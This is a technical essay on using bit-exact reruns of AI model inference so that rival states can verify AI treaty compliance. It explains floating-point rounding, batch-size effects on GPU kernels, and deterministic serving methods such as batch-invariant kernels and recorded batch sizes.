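# Reproducible AI computation as a way for distrustful parties to check each other

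## Checking a computation by running it again

A computation is reproducible when anyone who runs the same program on the same input gets the same result. Two parties who distrust each other can therefore check a computation by each running the program on their own machine and comparing the results. Researchers who study how states might police an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up the method, since rival governments are unlikely to accept each other's word about what their computers did.

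Two rival states that have agreed not to build AI data centres above a certain size could check each other by running the same AI model on the same satellite images of both territories. They jointly choose a model that picks out probable data centres, and each state runs it at home on its own chips. Each then computes a digest of the output, a short string of characters that changes if the output changes at all, and they compare digests. If the digests match, both states have the same list of suspect buildings, and neither can later claim that its copy of the model found nothing.

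The case is hypothetical, though most of its parts exist. According to its *Methodology*, the research institute Epoch AI already finds data centres from news reports and satellite imagery and works out their size with the help of permits and company disclosures. The International Atomic Energy Agency routinely uses satellite images to evaluate what states report about their nuclear activities, a precedent that *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites. In *Inspections without Inspectors*, Morić and Korda (2025) propose replacing on-site inspection with satellites after New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026. They expect AI-assisted imagery to detect, classify and count bombers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, of which six include satellite surveillance and three include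 rerunning declared computations.

Each state should run the model at home because inspectors cannot watch a chip compute, and the two sides may not find a Single machine they both trust. Cold War verification, by contrast, often relied on watching. AMC Insights (2026) recounts how thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A shared trusted machine would solve the problem for chips, but *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of hardware checks which concludes that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A forum post, *If you can't trust then verify*, claims without giving a source that decades of US–Russian talks never produced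 a chip design that both sides trusted, though each side trusted its own domestic chips.

### Two uses of a rerun

Rerunning a computation can serve two purposes. In the satellite case (use A), the two states check the output of a shared model. Both have the model, the program and the images, and nothing about the computation is secret. Each state can therefore get the result on its own, and the two compare their results to reach a common finding.

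In use B, one state checks what the other says its own chips computed. For example, a state declares that one of its data centres spent the month answering customers' questions with a certain model, and its rival wants to know whether that is true. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), calls the party that makes such a claim the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. In use A, each state is both at once. In use B, the verifier usually has neither the model nor the customers' questions, and the prover does not want to hand them over, so the rerun has to take place somewhere that keeps both private. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests a data centre that both sides have verified and that can compute on private data. An article in Lawfare describes cryptographic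 methods that let one party prove the result of running agreed code on data it keeps to itself.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification in general as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. That definition fits use B exactly. In use A, the suspicious action is the construction of a building, and both states use the computation only to examine it.

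The difference matters most when results do not match. In use A, the two states have different lists and cannot yet tell whose machine went wrong. In use B, a mismatch counts as evidence against the prover, so if chips also produce mismatches when the prover is honest, the verifier will accuse innocent people.

### What the chips compute

An AI model of this kind consists of a program and a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training is the long computation that sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples. Inference is the use of the finished weights on new input, for example to read a satellite image.

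A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (Many current models also accept images and answer in text, so we can suppose the satellite model does too.) In one forward pass, the program takes the tokens so far, combines them with all the model's weights through multiplication and addition, and produces a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The program then picks a token, appends it, and runs another forward pass to get the next one.

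There are two common ways of picking. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest logit. Random decoding first turns the logits z into probabilities with the formula

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

and then draws a token according to them. T is the temperature; the closer it comes to 0, the more of the probability goes to the top token, which is why engineers describe greedy decoding as temperature 0. Suppose that only two tokens are in play, "yes" with a logit of 2 and "no" with a logit of 1. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.27. Greedy decoding answers "yes" every time, and random decoding answers "no" in roughly one run out of four.

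Random decoding doesn't rule out an exact rerun, because the computer generates its random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. Baker and colleagues list deliberate randomness among six obstacles to repeating inference exactly. Their remedy is for the prover to record its seeds and share them.

Most of this work happens on GPUs, chips with thousands of arithmetic units that operate in parallel. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as a matrix multiplication, and a forward pass runs a long series of kernels. Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is computed by multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products, often thousands of them.

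### Digests and commitments

The digest in the satellite case comes from a cryptographic hash function. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so the parties can treat files with equal digests as identical. But changing one bit of a file gives an unrelated digest, so comparing digests can't show whether two outputs differ only in the seventh decimal of one logit or came from different models. A party that wants to know how far apart the outputs are has to see the numbers themselves.

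A hash also lets a party commit to data before revealing it. The satellite case needs this because if one state announces the hash of its output first, the other can repeat it without running the computation. Each state should therefore publish a hash of its output together with its own name and a long random number, and reveal what it hashed only when both hashes are public. Without the random number, a rival could guess a short output such as "yes" and hash it to check the guess. Including the name prevents a rival from copying the whole commitment and later copying what the other state reveals.

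In use B, the commitment has to cover the data that went in and out of the prover's machines at the time. Cankaya and colleagues propose tapping every data cable between a data centre and the outside world and hashing the traffic. The verifier receives only the hashes. Later it can pick one and demand that the prover send the data behind it to a secure facility for a rerun. The prover can't substitute a more innocent-looking record, because the substitute would have a different hash.

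### What a match might be taken to show

If the digests match, the two states can be confident that their outputs are identical bit for bit. They still need separate evidence for each of three other claims: that both ran the agreed program, that the inputs were authentic, and that the answer is right.

How strongly a match supports the claim about the program depends on what the digest covers. If it covers only a single "yes" or "no", a model that needs much less compute will often produce the same answer, as will a random guess. If it covers every logit for every token, a different model has practically no chance of reproducing it, although a state could still have got the numbers from somebody else who ran the program. This is fairly harmless for use A but matters more for use B, which concerns what the prover's own chips did. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that companies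 must run the model they claim to run and not a cheaper one.

A match also doesn't show where the images came from. If somebody doctored a file before it reached the two states, both runs will produce the same misleading result. Hashing the image only establishes that both used the same file. Morić and Korda try to limit such deception in the nuclear case by letting the inspecting side choose the place and time of an observation. Even a genuine image can mislead. Under their proposal, a satellite could count the re-entry vehicles on an opened missile, but nobody could tell from orbit which ones hold warheads and which are decoys.

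Two parties can reproduce a computation exactly and still get a wrong answer. Koopmanschap and Barten report the results of a classifier, published by Joshua Clymer in 2025, that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre in its sample with a power capacity above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. It missed only four sites, between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts, so the exact boundary is uncertain, but there is a physical reason to expect one somewhere in that region. A 10-megawatt site holds about 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips and needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which look odd on such a small building. A 1-megawatt site usually has an air-cooled chiller of the kind found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. If two states ran this classifier on the 3.2-megawatt site, their outputs would match to the last bit, and both would wrongly show no data centre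 there. A treaty might well need to cover such a site, since *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes monitoring clusters from 16 H100s upwards.

The same gap exists in use B. Cankaya and colleagues treat replaying a record to see whether it matches and judging whether the computation was legal as separate tasks. Baker and colleagues likewise separate checking that outputs "were generated as claimed" from checking that the declared models, data and code have the required properties. They add that somebody still has to work out whether the technical rule serves the policy it was written for, which rerunning the computation cannot settle.

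Engineers can test by experiment whether honest runs produce the same bits, but they cannot settle in the same way whether the model's answer is right, especially when its makers cannot explain its choices.

### Rounding and the order of addition

The engineering question is harder than it looks because computers store most fractions in floating-point form, a version of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates the consequence with a simplified three-digit format. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, which has five digits, so the format keeps 1250 and the remaining 3.4 is lost.

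Real formats have more digits and the same problem. Here is an example from the post that anyone can try in the programming language Python:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the 64-bit format that Python uses, neighbouring numbers near 1e20 (10 to the power of 20) are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 changes nothing, and the subtraction then leaves zero. In the second line, the large numbers cancel before 0.1 is added. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c). Swapping the two numbers in a single addition doesn't change the result, but grouping the additions differently can, because the machine rounds each partial sum.

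These errors also occur with much smaller numbers. Thinking Machines took eight values (1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives), which sum to exactly zero, and added them in 10,000 random orders. They got 102 different results. All were less than one part in 10^16, but each would produce a different digest.

AI models mostly use shorter number formats than Python does. FP32 has 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the digits, or about seven decimal digits. The 16-bit format bf16 keeps the sign and the eight exponent bits but only seven bits for the digits, so it covers the same range of sizes with between two and three decimal digits. It halves the memory the weights take up, but between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 in bf16 therefore gives 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again, but adding the two ones first gives 258.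 In FP32, the same problem starts at 16,777,216. GPU kernels therefore commonly multiply bf16 numbers and keep the running sum in FP32, which reduces the errors but doesn't remove them.

Errors of this size often don't change the text that a model produces. But greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, and when the top two logits are nearly equal, a rounding error can reverse their order. The program then appends a different token, and every later forward pass starts from a different text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that, with bf16 and greedy decoding, the accuracy of one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, varied by up to 9%, and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens, depending on the number and type of GPUs and on how many requests they processed together. The paper traces the variation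 to the non-associativity of floating-point addition. A verifier who compared digests of these runs would have wrongly concluded that someone had cheated.

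## Why two runs of the same model can differ

Rounding alone doesn't make two runs differ, because a computer that adds the same numbers in the same order rounds them the same way every time. For honest runs to disagree, something has to change the order of the additions, the arithmetic of a single step, or the input. Engineers call a system "deterministic" when it has any one of three properties, which a verifier needs to keep apart:

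- Run-to-run determinism: the same program, input and machine setup give the same bits every time.
- Batch invariance: the result for one request does not depend on how many other requests the machine processes with it. (Servers handle requests in groups, called batches, because this uses the chip more efficiently.)
- Bitwise reproducibility: honest runs on different machines give identical bits.

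A system can have run-to-run determinism without being batch-invariant or giving the same results on different hardware and software. Thinking Machines multiplied a matrix of 2,048 rows by a second matrix on a GPU, then repeated the multiplication with the first row alone. Each row represents one request, and mathematically its result doesn't depend on the other rows. The two results for the first row differed by up to 1,669.25. (The example is extreme because the products reach a million in size and mostly cancel, which leaves a lot of rounding error.) The same script gives the same discrepancy every time, so it has run-to-run determinism but isn't batch-invariant. A different GPU or a different version of PyTorch, the software library, may give a different discrepancy.

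NVIDIA makes a similar distinction in its library for summing long lists. Users can choose between no guarantee of identical results, identical results on the same GPU (the default), and identical results on different GPUs.

### How the order of addition changes

To multiply two matrices, a kernel divides the result into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to one of the GPU's cores. The core works through the products for its tile in chunks and adds them to a running sum. Engineers choose the tile shape for speed, but it also affects how the kernel groups the additions, and therefore determines which arithmetic the kernel performs (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*). Some other speed settings are harmless. For example, loading data further ahead doesn't change the order in which the kernel adds the numbers.

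A kernel can also split the list of products for each entry between cores. In an example from Thinking Machines, a result of 1,024 by 1,024 entries with tiles of 128 by 128 has only 64 tiles, so it occupies 64 of an H100's 132 cores. If two cores each add half of the products for a tile and then combine their partial sums, the kernel uses 128 cores, but the additions are grouped differently, which can change the result. In bf16, for instance, adding 256, 1 and 1 in order gives 256, but the sum is 258 if the split puts the two ones together.

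The same thing happens when several GPUs share one multiplication. It doesn't happen when each GPU handles whole layers of the model and passes the result on, because each sum is then computed on a single GPU. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran a model this way on one, two and four GPUs and got bit-identical results.

Batch size matters because it changes the shape of the matrices. NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, uses an unpublished rule to select a kernel based on the matrix dimensions. A larger batch may lead it to select a kernel with different tiles or a different split. For a single request, the fastest kernels usually don't use the matrix units at all.

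Batch size affects outputs irregularly. Cankaya found that moving from a batch of four to a batch of five sometimes left the first request's output unchanged, and that only the number of other requests mattered, not their content. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared batches of 8, 16 and 32 with single requests on a small Qwen model. Batch size had no effect with 512-token texts, but with 384-token texts a batch of 8 changed the gap between the top two logits at 53.5% of the steps, while a batch of 32 changed it at none. An engineer who tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that the system was batch-invariant.

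Some software picks kernels by timing several candidates on the machine and keeping the fastest. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same search on three types of NVIDIA GPU, and the result was the same on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. When they repeated the search on one GPU, the result changed for one of the nine shapes, because timing noise changed which of several nearly equal candidates measured fastest. Restarting a program that picks kernels this way could therefore change its output even on the same chip.

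In all these cases the order is fixed once the kernel is running, but with atomic additions it isn't. If 100 cores each hold one number and all add it to the same place in memory, an atomic addition ensures that every number gets counted, but the cores add their numbers in the order they finish. That order depends on things like memory traffic and temperature, so the kernel isn't even deterministic from run to run.

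Atomic additions have become rare in inference. In Cankaya's tests, they appeared only in certain kernels for models with weights compressed to integers. One compressed version of Qwen 3 8B gave identical results on every run with the serving program's usual kernel. When Cankaya disabled that kernel, the program switched to one that uses atomic additions, and repeated runs diverged.

### Arithmetic that depends on the chip and the software

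Even with the same order of addition, two chips may round differently inside the matrix unit. The matrix unit of NVIDIA's A100 adds eight bf16 products to the running sum in one step. Cankaya, citing earlier measurements of the chip, reports that it first aligns the numbers with the largest one and cuts off the digits that don't fit, instead of rounding to the nearest value as is standard in floating-point arithmetic. NVIDIA doesn't document this behaviour, which varies between generations of its chips and between makers. Computing in FP32 may not avoid the problem, because according to Cooper and colleagues, the matrix units on recent NVIDIA GPUs commonly handle FP32 multiplications in TF32, a format that keeps only ten bits for the digits, unless the engineer turns this off.

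Besides multiplication and addition, a forward pass uses exponentials and square roots. The formula that turns logits into probabilities needs exponentials, and the model also uses that formula internally many times. Square roots help keep its intermediate values at a steady size. GPUs have special circuits that approximate these functions using built-in tables. Cankaya found that the circuits always return the same answer for the same input, but that the answer can be off by up to two units in the last digit. Another type of chip, or an ordinary processor that computes the function more accurately, will sometimes return a different answer.

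Two chips of the same model have the same design, so neither the matrix unit nor these circuits should make them produce different results. Cankaya rented A100s from two cloud companies and got bit-for-bit identical results from both.

Software versions need to match too. Cankaya also ran one model on A100s under versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming toolkit, and the model's intermediate values differed by 1–5%. The values did not change between versions 12.8 and 12.9, apparently because the update contained no new matrix kernels for that chip. NVIDIA guarantees identical bits only within one toolkit version, on GPUs with the same architecture and the same number of cores, according to documentation that a developer quotes in the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*. Yang and colleagues explain that when a program comes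 without finished machine code, the driver produces that code at load time, so a driver update can change the bits even if the program stays the same.

Two runs can also differ because their software uses different algorithms for the same operation. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compares two implementations of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. In FP32, their logits all agreed to within 0.0001. In bf16, switching implementations changed the token that greedy decoding picked on 8.0% of the prompts.

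### Mismatches with a mundane cause

Some mismatches come from the input rather than the kernels. The standard prompt template for Meta's Llama 3.2 inserts a date into the model's input. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests past midnight, the date changed, so the same question produced two different inputs. The resulting mismatches looked exactly like differences between GPUs and affected up to 37.60% of the prompts in tests that otherwise showed no disagreement. They solved the problem by fixing the date. Two states could guard against such errors by hashing the tokens that enter the model rather than the question as typed.

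A default setting can cause even more mismatches. Developers often publish one set of weights, which the serving software converts to one of two 16-bit formats, bf16 or fp16. Fp16 has ten bits for the digits, compared with seven in bf16, but covers a smaller range. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on the same GPU. Repeated runs within each format were bit-for-bit identical, but between 49% and 100% of the prompts, depending on the model and the task, gave different texts in the two formats. Two parties using different formats could therefore each test their own system, find it repeatable, and still fail to match each other's output.

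### Thread timing or batch size?

The usual explanation for varying answers from language models used to be that a GPU's thousands of parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the floating-point sums. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, an earlier version of *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, describe the order of a sum as "determined by thread scheduling".

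Thinking Machines quotes a passage from this paper in a post as an example of the view it rejects. It points out that multiplying the same two bf16 matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives the same bits every time, even though the threads run in parallel. Thread timing affects a sum only through something like an atomic addition, and a typical forward pass contains none. But the number of people using the server varies, which changes the batch size, and the batch size changes the kernels. The server is deterministic in that the same requests, batched the same way, would give the same answers. However, a single user has no control over the other requests and sees answers that vary for no apparent reason.

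To see how much outputs vary, the company gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the company switched to batch-invariant kernels, which slow down matrix multiplication by about 20%, all 1,000 texts were identical.

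This doesn't quite settle the matter, because the new kernels would also have removed any atomic additions. But Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty separated the two explanations by running a set of texts through a small model one at a time, repeating this, and then running the same texts in batches of 32. Repetition changed the top token at none of 32,640 steps, while batching changed it at 320 of them in bf16. Cankaya's repeated runs also matched exactly, except with the few kernels that use atomic additions. The measurements by Yuan and colleagues fit the newer explanation too, since they compared different GPU types, numbers of GPUs and batch sizes, all of which change the order of addition regardless of thread timing. So I think the newer explanation is right for most current inference, and the older one is right for the kernels that still use atomic additions.

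Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) give a third account in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*. They inspected the machine instructions and found that most kernels do their internal arithmetic in FP32 and round to 16 bits only when they write out the result. They attribute the instability to this final rounding and show that the error then grows from layer to layer. This helps explain why a small discrepancy becomes large, but not how it starts, because two runs with identical FP32 results would also round to identical 16-bit results.

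### From a rounding error to a different text

The gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers widens as the numbers get larger. It is about 0.008 between 1 and 2, and 8 between 1,024 and 2,048 (*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, 2026). The logits in the following example lie between 8 and 16, where the gap is 1/16, or 0.0625.

Suppose that "Queens" has an exact logit of 12.033 and "New" has 12.030. The nearest bf16 numbers are 12 and 12.0625, and their midpoint is 12.03125. "Queens" therefore rounds up to 12.0625 while "New" rounds down to 12, and greedy decoding picks "Queens". If a different reduction order lowers both sums by 0.002 before the final rounding, both logits become 12, and the program breaks the tie, typically by taking the token that comes first in the model's vocabulary. If the new order instead lowers "Queens" by 0.003 and raises "New" by 0.003, "Queens" rounds to 12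 and "New" to 12.0625, so greedy decoding picks "New".

Exact ties of this kind are common. Du and colleagues looked at 59 prompts on which a small model gave different texts in bf16 and fp16. In 30 of them, the top two bf16 logits were exactly equal where the texts split. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The gap between the two logits, calculated from these probabilities, was 0.125 in the first run, which is two bf16 steps for numbers between 8 and 16, and practically zero in the second.

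The discrepancy can also exceed one step, because errors build up over the layers. In the bf16 test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, about half of the gaps between the top two logits didn't change. The smallest nonzero change was exactly 0.0625, and one in a thousand gaps changed by 0.375 or more.

Once a single token has changed, nothing pulls the two runs back together. A long answer therefore has many chances to go wrong. If each token has a probability p of changing, and we treat the tokens as independent, then the chance that a text of L tokens changes somewhere is

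1 − (1 − p)^L

The 320 changes in 32,640 steps correspond to a p of about 1%. At that rate, 63% of texts would differ after 100 tokens. The formula is a rough guide. When Cooper and colleagues used it with their own measurements for larger models, it typically predicted about one and a half times the divergence they observed.

Computing with more digits makes a change less likely but doesn't rule it out. Cooper and colleagues found that the share of steps at risk shrinks in proportion to the size of the error but never reaches zero. In one test by Yuan and colleagues, a reasoning model answered the same mathematics problems on several hardware configurations. More than 90% of the answers diverged at some point when the model ran in bf16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

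Yuan and colleagues also measured what this does to a model's test scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The abstract's figures for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 9% and 9,000 tokens, come from one of the tests, AIME'24, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. The detailed results give these figures as standard deviations, 9.15 percentage points in accuracy and about 9,190 tokens in length, so the full spread must be wider. The best and worst of 12 scores with a standard deviation of 9.15 points must lie at least 17.5 points apart, or at least six problems on this test. In FP32, the standard deviation was zero.

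The two models that don't write out long chains of reasoning varied much less on AIME'24, by under 2 points. Their answer lengths varied by about 120 to 210 tokens, though this comparison isn't quite fair because their answers had a limit of 2,048 tokens, while the reasoning models had a limit of 32,768.

Two runs can produce different text but reach the same answer. When Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write short computer programs in bf16 and in fp16, 26.2% of the pairs were identical token for token, but 97.6% agreed on whether the program passed its tests. On school mathematics problems, however, changing the format changed whether the answer was right for 19% of the prompts. If two states hash the full text of a model's answer about a satellite image, the hashes may differ even though both runs found the same buildings.

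## Exact repetition on one kind of chip

Two parties that run the same weights and software on the same model of chip have removed most causes of a mismatch. The main remaining cause is batch size. Engineers can make the result independent of batch size, or leave the server as it is and record the batch size at every step so a checker can recreate it.

In use A, batching is easy to avoid. The two states have no customers waiting, so they can agree to process the satellite images one at a time. In use B, the prover runs a service, and a server that stops batching requests as they arrive loses much of its throughput (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-42*).

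### Kernels that ignore the batch

A batch-invariant kernel adds up the numbers for each request in the same order at every batch size. Thinking Machines explains how to write one for each of the three language-model operations that involve long sums.

The easiest is normalization, which keeps the model's intermediate values at a steady size. A common version, RMSNorm, turns a token's list of numbers x into

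y_i = w_i · x_i / √(mean of all x_j²)

where the w_i are part of the model's weights. Only the mean involves a long sum, and the kernel leaves each token's sum to a single core. If there are more tokens than cores, each core handles several in turn. If there are fewer, some cores have nothing to do. A kernel built purely for speed would then split each sum between cores, but the batch-invariant kernel accepts the waste.

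For matrix multiplication, the kernel uses the same tile shape and matrix-unit instruction for every batch size, and never splits a sum. This is slow for small batches, because an instruction designed for 256 rows does the same work when only 32 rows contain data.

Attention is harder to make reproducible. For every token it has processed, the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, in the KV cache. Attention compares the current token with all the keys and computes a weighted sum of the values. Suppose the kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and the cache already holds 80 tokens when 48 new ones arrive. If the kernel handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the first and two for the second, whereas a single list of 128 tokens fills four. The grouping then depends on how the server split the text. Writing the new keys and values into the cache before computing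 attention solves this, because the kernel then always works on one list.

With long texts, the kernel also has to split the sum, or most cores would be idle while the model generates one token at a time. A standard kernel divides the text evenly, but the number of parts can vary with the batch, so 1,000 tokens might be split into four parts of 250 in one batch and two parts of 500 in another. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the parts instead, so it always splits those 1,000 tokens into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

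The serving program also has to split prompts at these boundaries. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* gives an example in which SGLang, a popular open-source server, receives two 6,000-token prompts together and processes them in chunks of up to 8,192 tokens. By default, SGLang fills the first chunk with the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. If the attention kernel works in parts of 2,048 tokens, the split falls 144 tokens into the second prompt's second part. SGLang's deterministic mode puts only 2,048 tokens of the second prompt in the first chunk and leaves the rest for the next. In one test with 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, and the deterministic mode produced one.

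### What a fixed order costs

Thinking Machines had Qwen3-8B write 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens on one GPU. The standard server, vLLM, took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34% with its two fastest attention kernels and recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging.

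Researchers proposing alternatives measured larger slowdowns. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24–36% on large collections of requests, and by 56% when it served only 11 requests at once. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, ran larger models on four H100s and found that the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard modes. The largest slowdowns occurred on overloaded servers, where the queue of requests kept growing.

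Part of the slowdown comes from less optimized kernels rather than from the fixed order. Yang and colleagues wrote matrix kernels in the programming language Triton and compared them with NVIDIA's cuBLAS. On large multiplications, Triton kernels that could add in any order reached 61–88% of cuBLAS's speed, and kernels that had to copy cuBLAS's order exactly reached 56–93%. But cuBLAS changes its order with the size of the matrix, as do the copies, so this doesn't show that a single order for all batch sizes would be as fast.

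The Chinese company DeepSeek says it has largely solved this problem. Its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference. DeepSeek uses two kernels for attention. If a GPU with 132 cores has to process 140 texts, the first kernel gives one text to each core, which would leave eight texts for a second round with 124 cores idle. The second kernel therefore spreads each of those eight texts over several cores, but adds the numbers in the same order as the first. For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own library, DeepGEMM, and mostly stopped splitting sums.

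*DeepSeek-V4* calls the overhead "negligible" for attention and "minimal" overall, but gives no timings in its description of the kernels. Xin and colleagues provide some outside support for low overhead in the matrix kernels. When they put DeepGEMM into a standard server, along with their own kernels for combining results across GPUs, GPU time per token rose by only 0.6% on one model and 2.8% on another.

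### Keeping the fast kernels

Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but that results still depend on the batch because the server uses it to choose between kernels. Their system, Detent, finds the few values through which the batch affects this choice and replaces them with constants. Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard servers. The engineer tunes the constants to the expected traffic. In the worst case, constants tuned for the wrong kind of traffic made the server 4.17 times slower than the right ones did. Different constants can also give different bits, so a prover would have to declare its constants along with its software versions.

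Another option is to keep the batch size constant. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processes each prompt on its own, then fills the empty places in the batch with dummy requests while the model generates its answers. One generation step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with the standard kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with this method.

Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, uses the fast kernels and corrects their output afterwards. The server generates, say, 64 tokens in whatever batch is convenient, then replays them in a single forward pass that always has the same shape. The replay takes much less GPU time per token because the GPU can process all 64 known tokens in parallel. If the replay produces a different token at position 20, the server keeps the first 19, uses the replay's token for position 20, and generates the rest again. It also overwrites the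 keys and values in the cache with those from the replay, so that small differences don't carry over. Users receive only tokens that have passed this check.

The paper calls the replay a verifier, but it runs on the operator's own server and protects against rounding differences, not a dishonest operator. Its main advantage is that only requests that need to be reproducible add overhead. With one such request among 11, the server produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 in SGLang's normal mode and 415 in its deterministic mode. This helps little in use B, because the verifier picks its samples afterwards and so every request has to be reproducible. In that case, Xin and colleagues found that their adaptation of LLM-42 had a median latency four to five times that of Detent.

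### Recording the conditions instead

Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, left the variation in place. The experiments used vLLM and Transformers, another common program for running models, without modifying them or turning on any deterministic setting. Most of the texts were about 10,000 tokens long. When comparing generation under different conditions, Cankaya fed in the same tokens each time, so that a single changed token couldn't derail the comparison. The probabilities of the top tokens matched bit for bit, as did internal values such as the keys, whenever five things were the same:

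- the model of chip
- the exact weights, including their number format
- the way the model is divided between GPUs
- the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at each forward pass

The first four rarely change while a server is running, and the batch size adds only one whole number per forward pass to the record, so the prover loses almost no speed. The verifier recreates the arithmetic on the same kind of chip or with a software emulator that Cankaya also built.

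A server that mixes prompts and answers in one forward pass also has to record each request's stage and the length of its text. Many servers reuse keys and values from earlier turns of a conversation. Xin and colleagues explain that this reuse can change how the attention kernel groups its sums, so the record should probably include it too.

The method fails for the few kernels that use atomic additions to unpack compressed weights, because nobody records the order in which the cores finish. Cankaya found that these kernels made the outputs of one model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, vary from run to run. An agreement could ban them, since other kernels do the same job without atomic additions.

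Recording has an advantage over removing the variation when the verifier is looking for hidden work. Suppose a prover declares a batch of eight requests but processes 16, using the other eight for something forbidden. With ordinary kernels, a rerun with a batch of eight will often give different bits. If the kernels are batch-invariant, the rerun matches either way, so the verifier can't infer the batch size from the outputs. Cankaya therefore suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose results depend on whatever the parties want to check.

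This signal isn't reliable because some batch sizes give the same bits. Cankaya found that batch size stopped affecting the prompt-processing stage for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. The contents of the other requests don't affect the bits either, so a prover could declare the true batch size and invent eight harmless requests. To catch this, the verifier needs a record of every request in the batch and has to be able to rerun any of them.

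### A commercial test

Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe a service that uses batch-invariant kernels and also records the chip model, the software versions and the random seed. The operator publishes an encrypted record of each request and its output. Anyone can challenge the result, in which case a committee reruns the request and compares the bytes. If too few members get the operator's output, the operator loses a deposit. The company reports the following results from its own tests:

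| Comparison | Identical results |
|---|---|
| Same machine, same GPU | 100% |
| Same machine, different number of GPUs of one type | 100% |
| Different machines, same GPU model | 100% |
| A100 and H100 | 0% |

The main experiment covered 10,000 runs on two H100 machines. The results agree with Cankaya's, but they come from a company that sells the service. The 0% match rate also overstates the difference between the two chips. The digests covered the logits, which differed by only about 10^-7, so a pair of runs could count as a mismatch even if both gave the same text.

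### When honest hardware fails

During testing, Alves and colleagues also got different results from the same computation because of faulty memory, so they made sure that error-correcting memory was on. Such memory uses extra bits to detect and repair small errors in the data, but it can't repair a wrong result from a defective arithmetic circuit. Engineers call it silent data corruption when hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error.

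The incident undermines the same paper's claim that an honest operator can never lose its deposit because honest reruns always match. We can't tell from it how common such faults are in a large data centre, which matters a great deal for a treaty. If a fault corrupted one record in 100,000, a verifier who reran 10,000 honest records would have roughly a 10% chance of finding at least one mismatch. Before an agreement begins, the states could estimate the real rate by running the same jobs repeatedly on many of their own chips.

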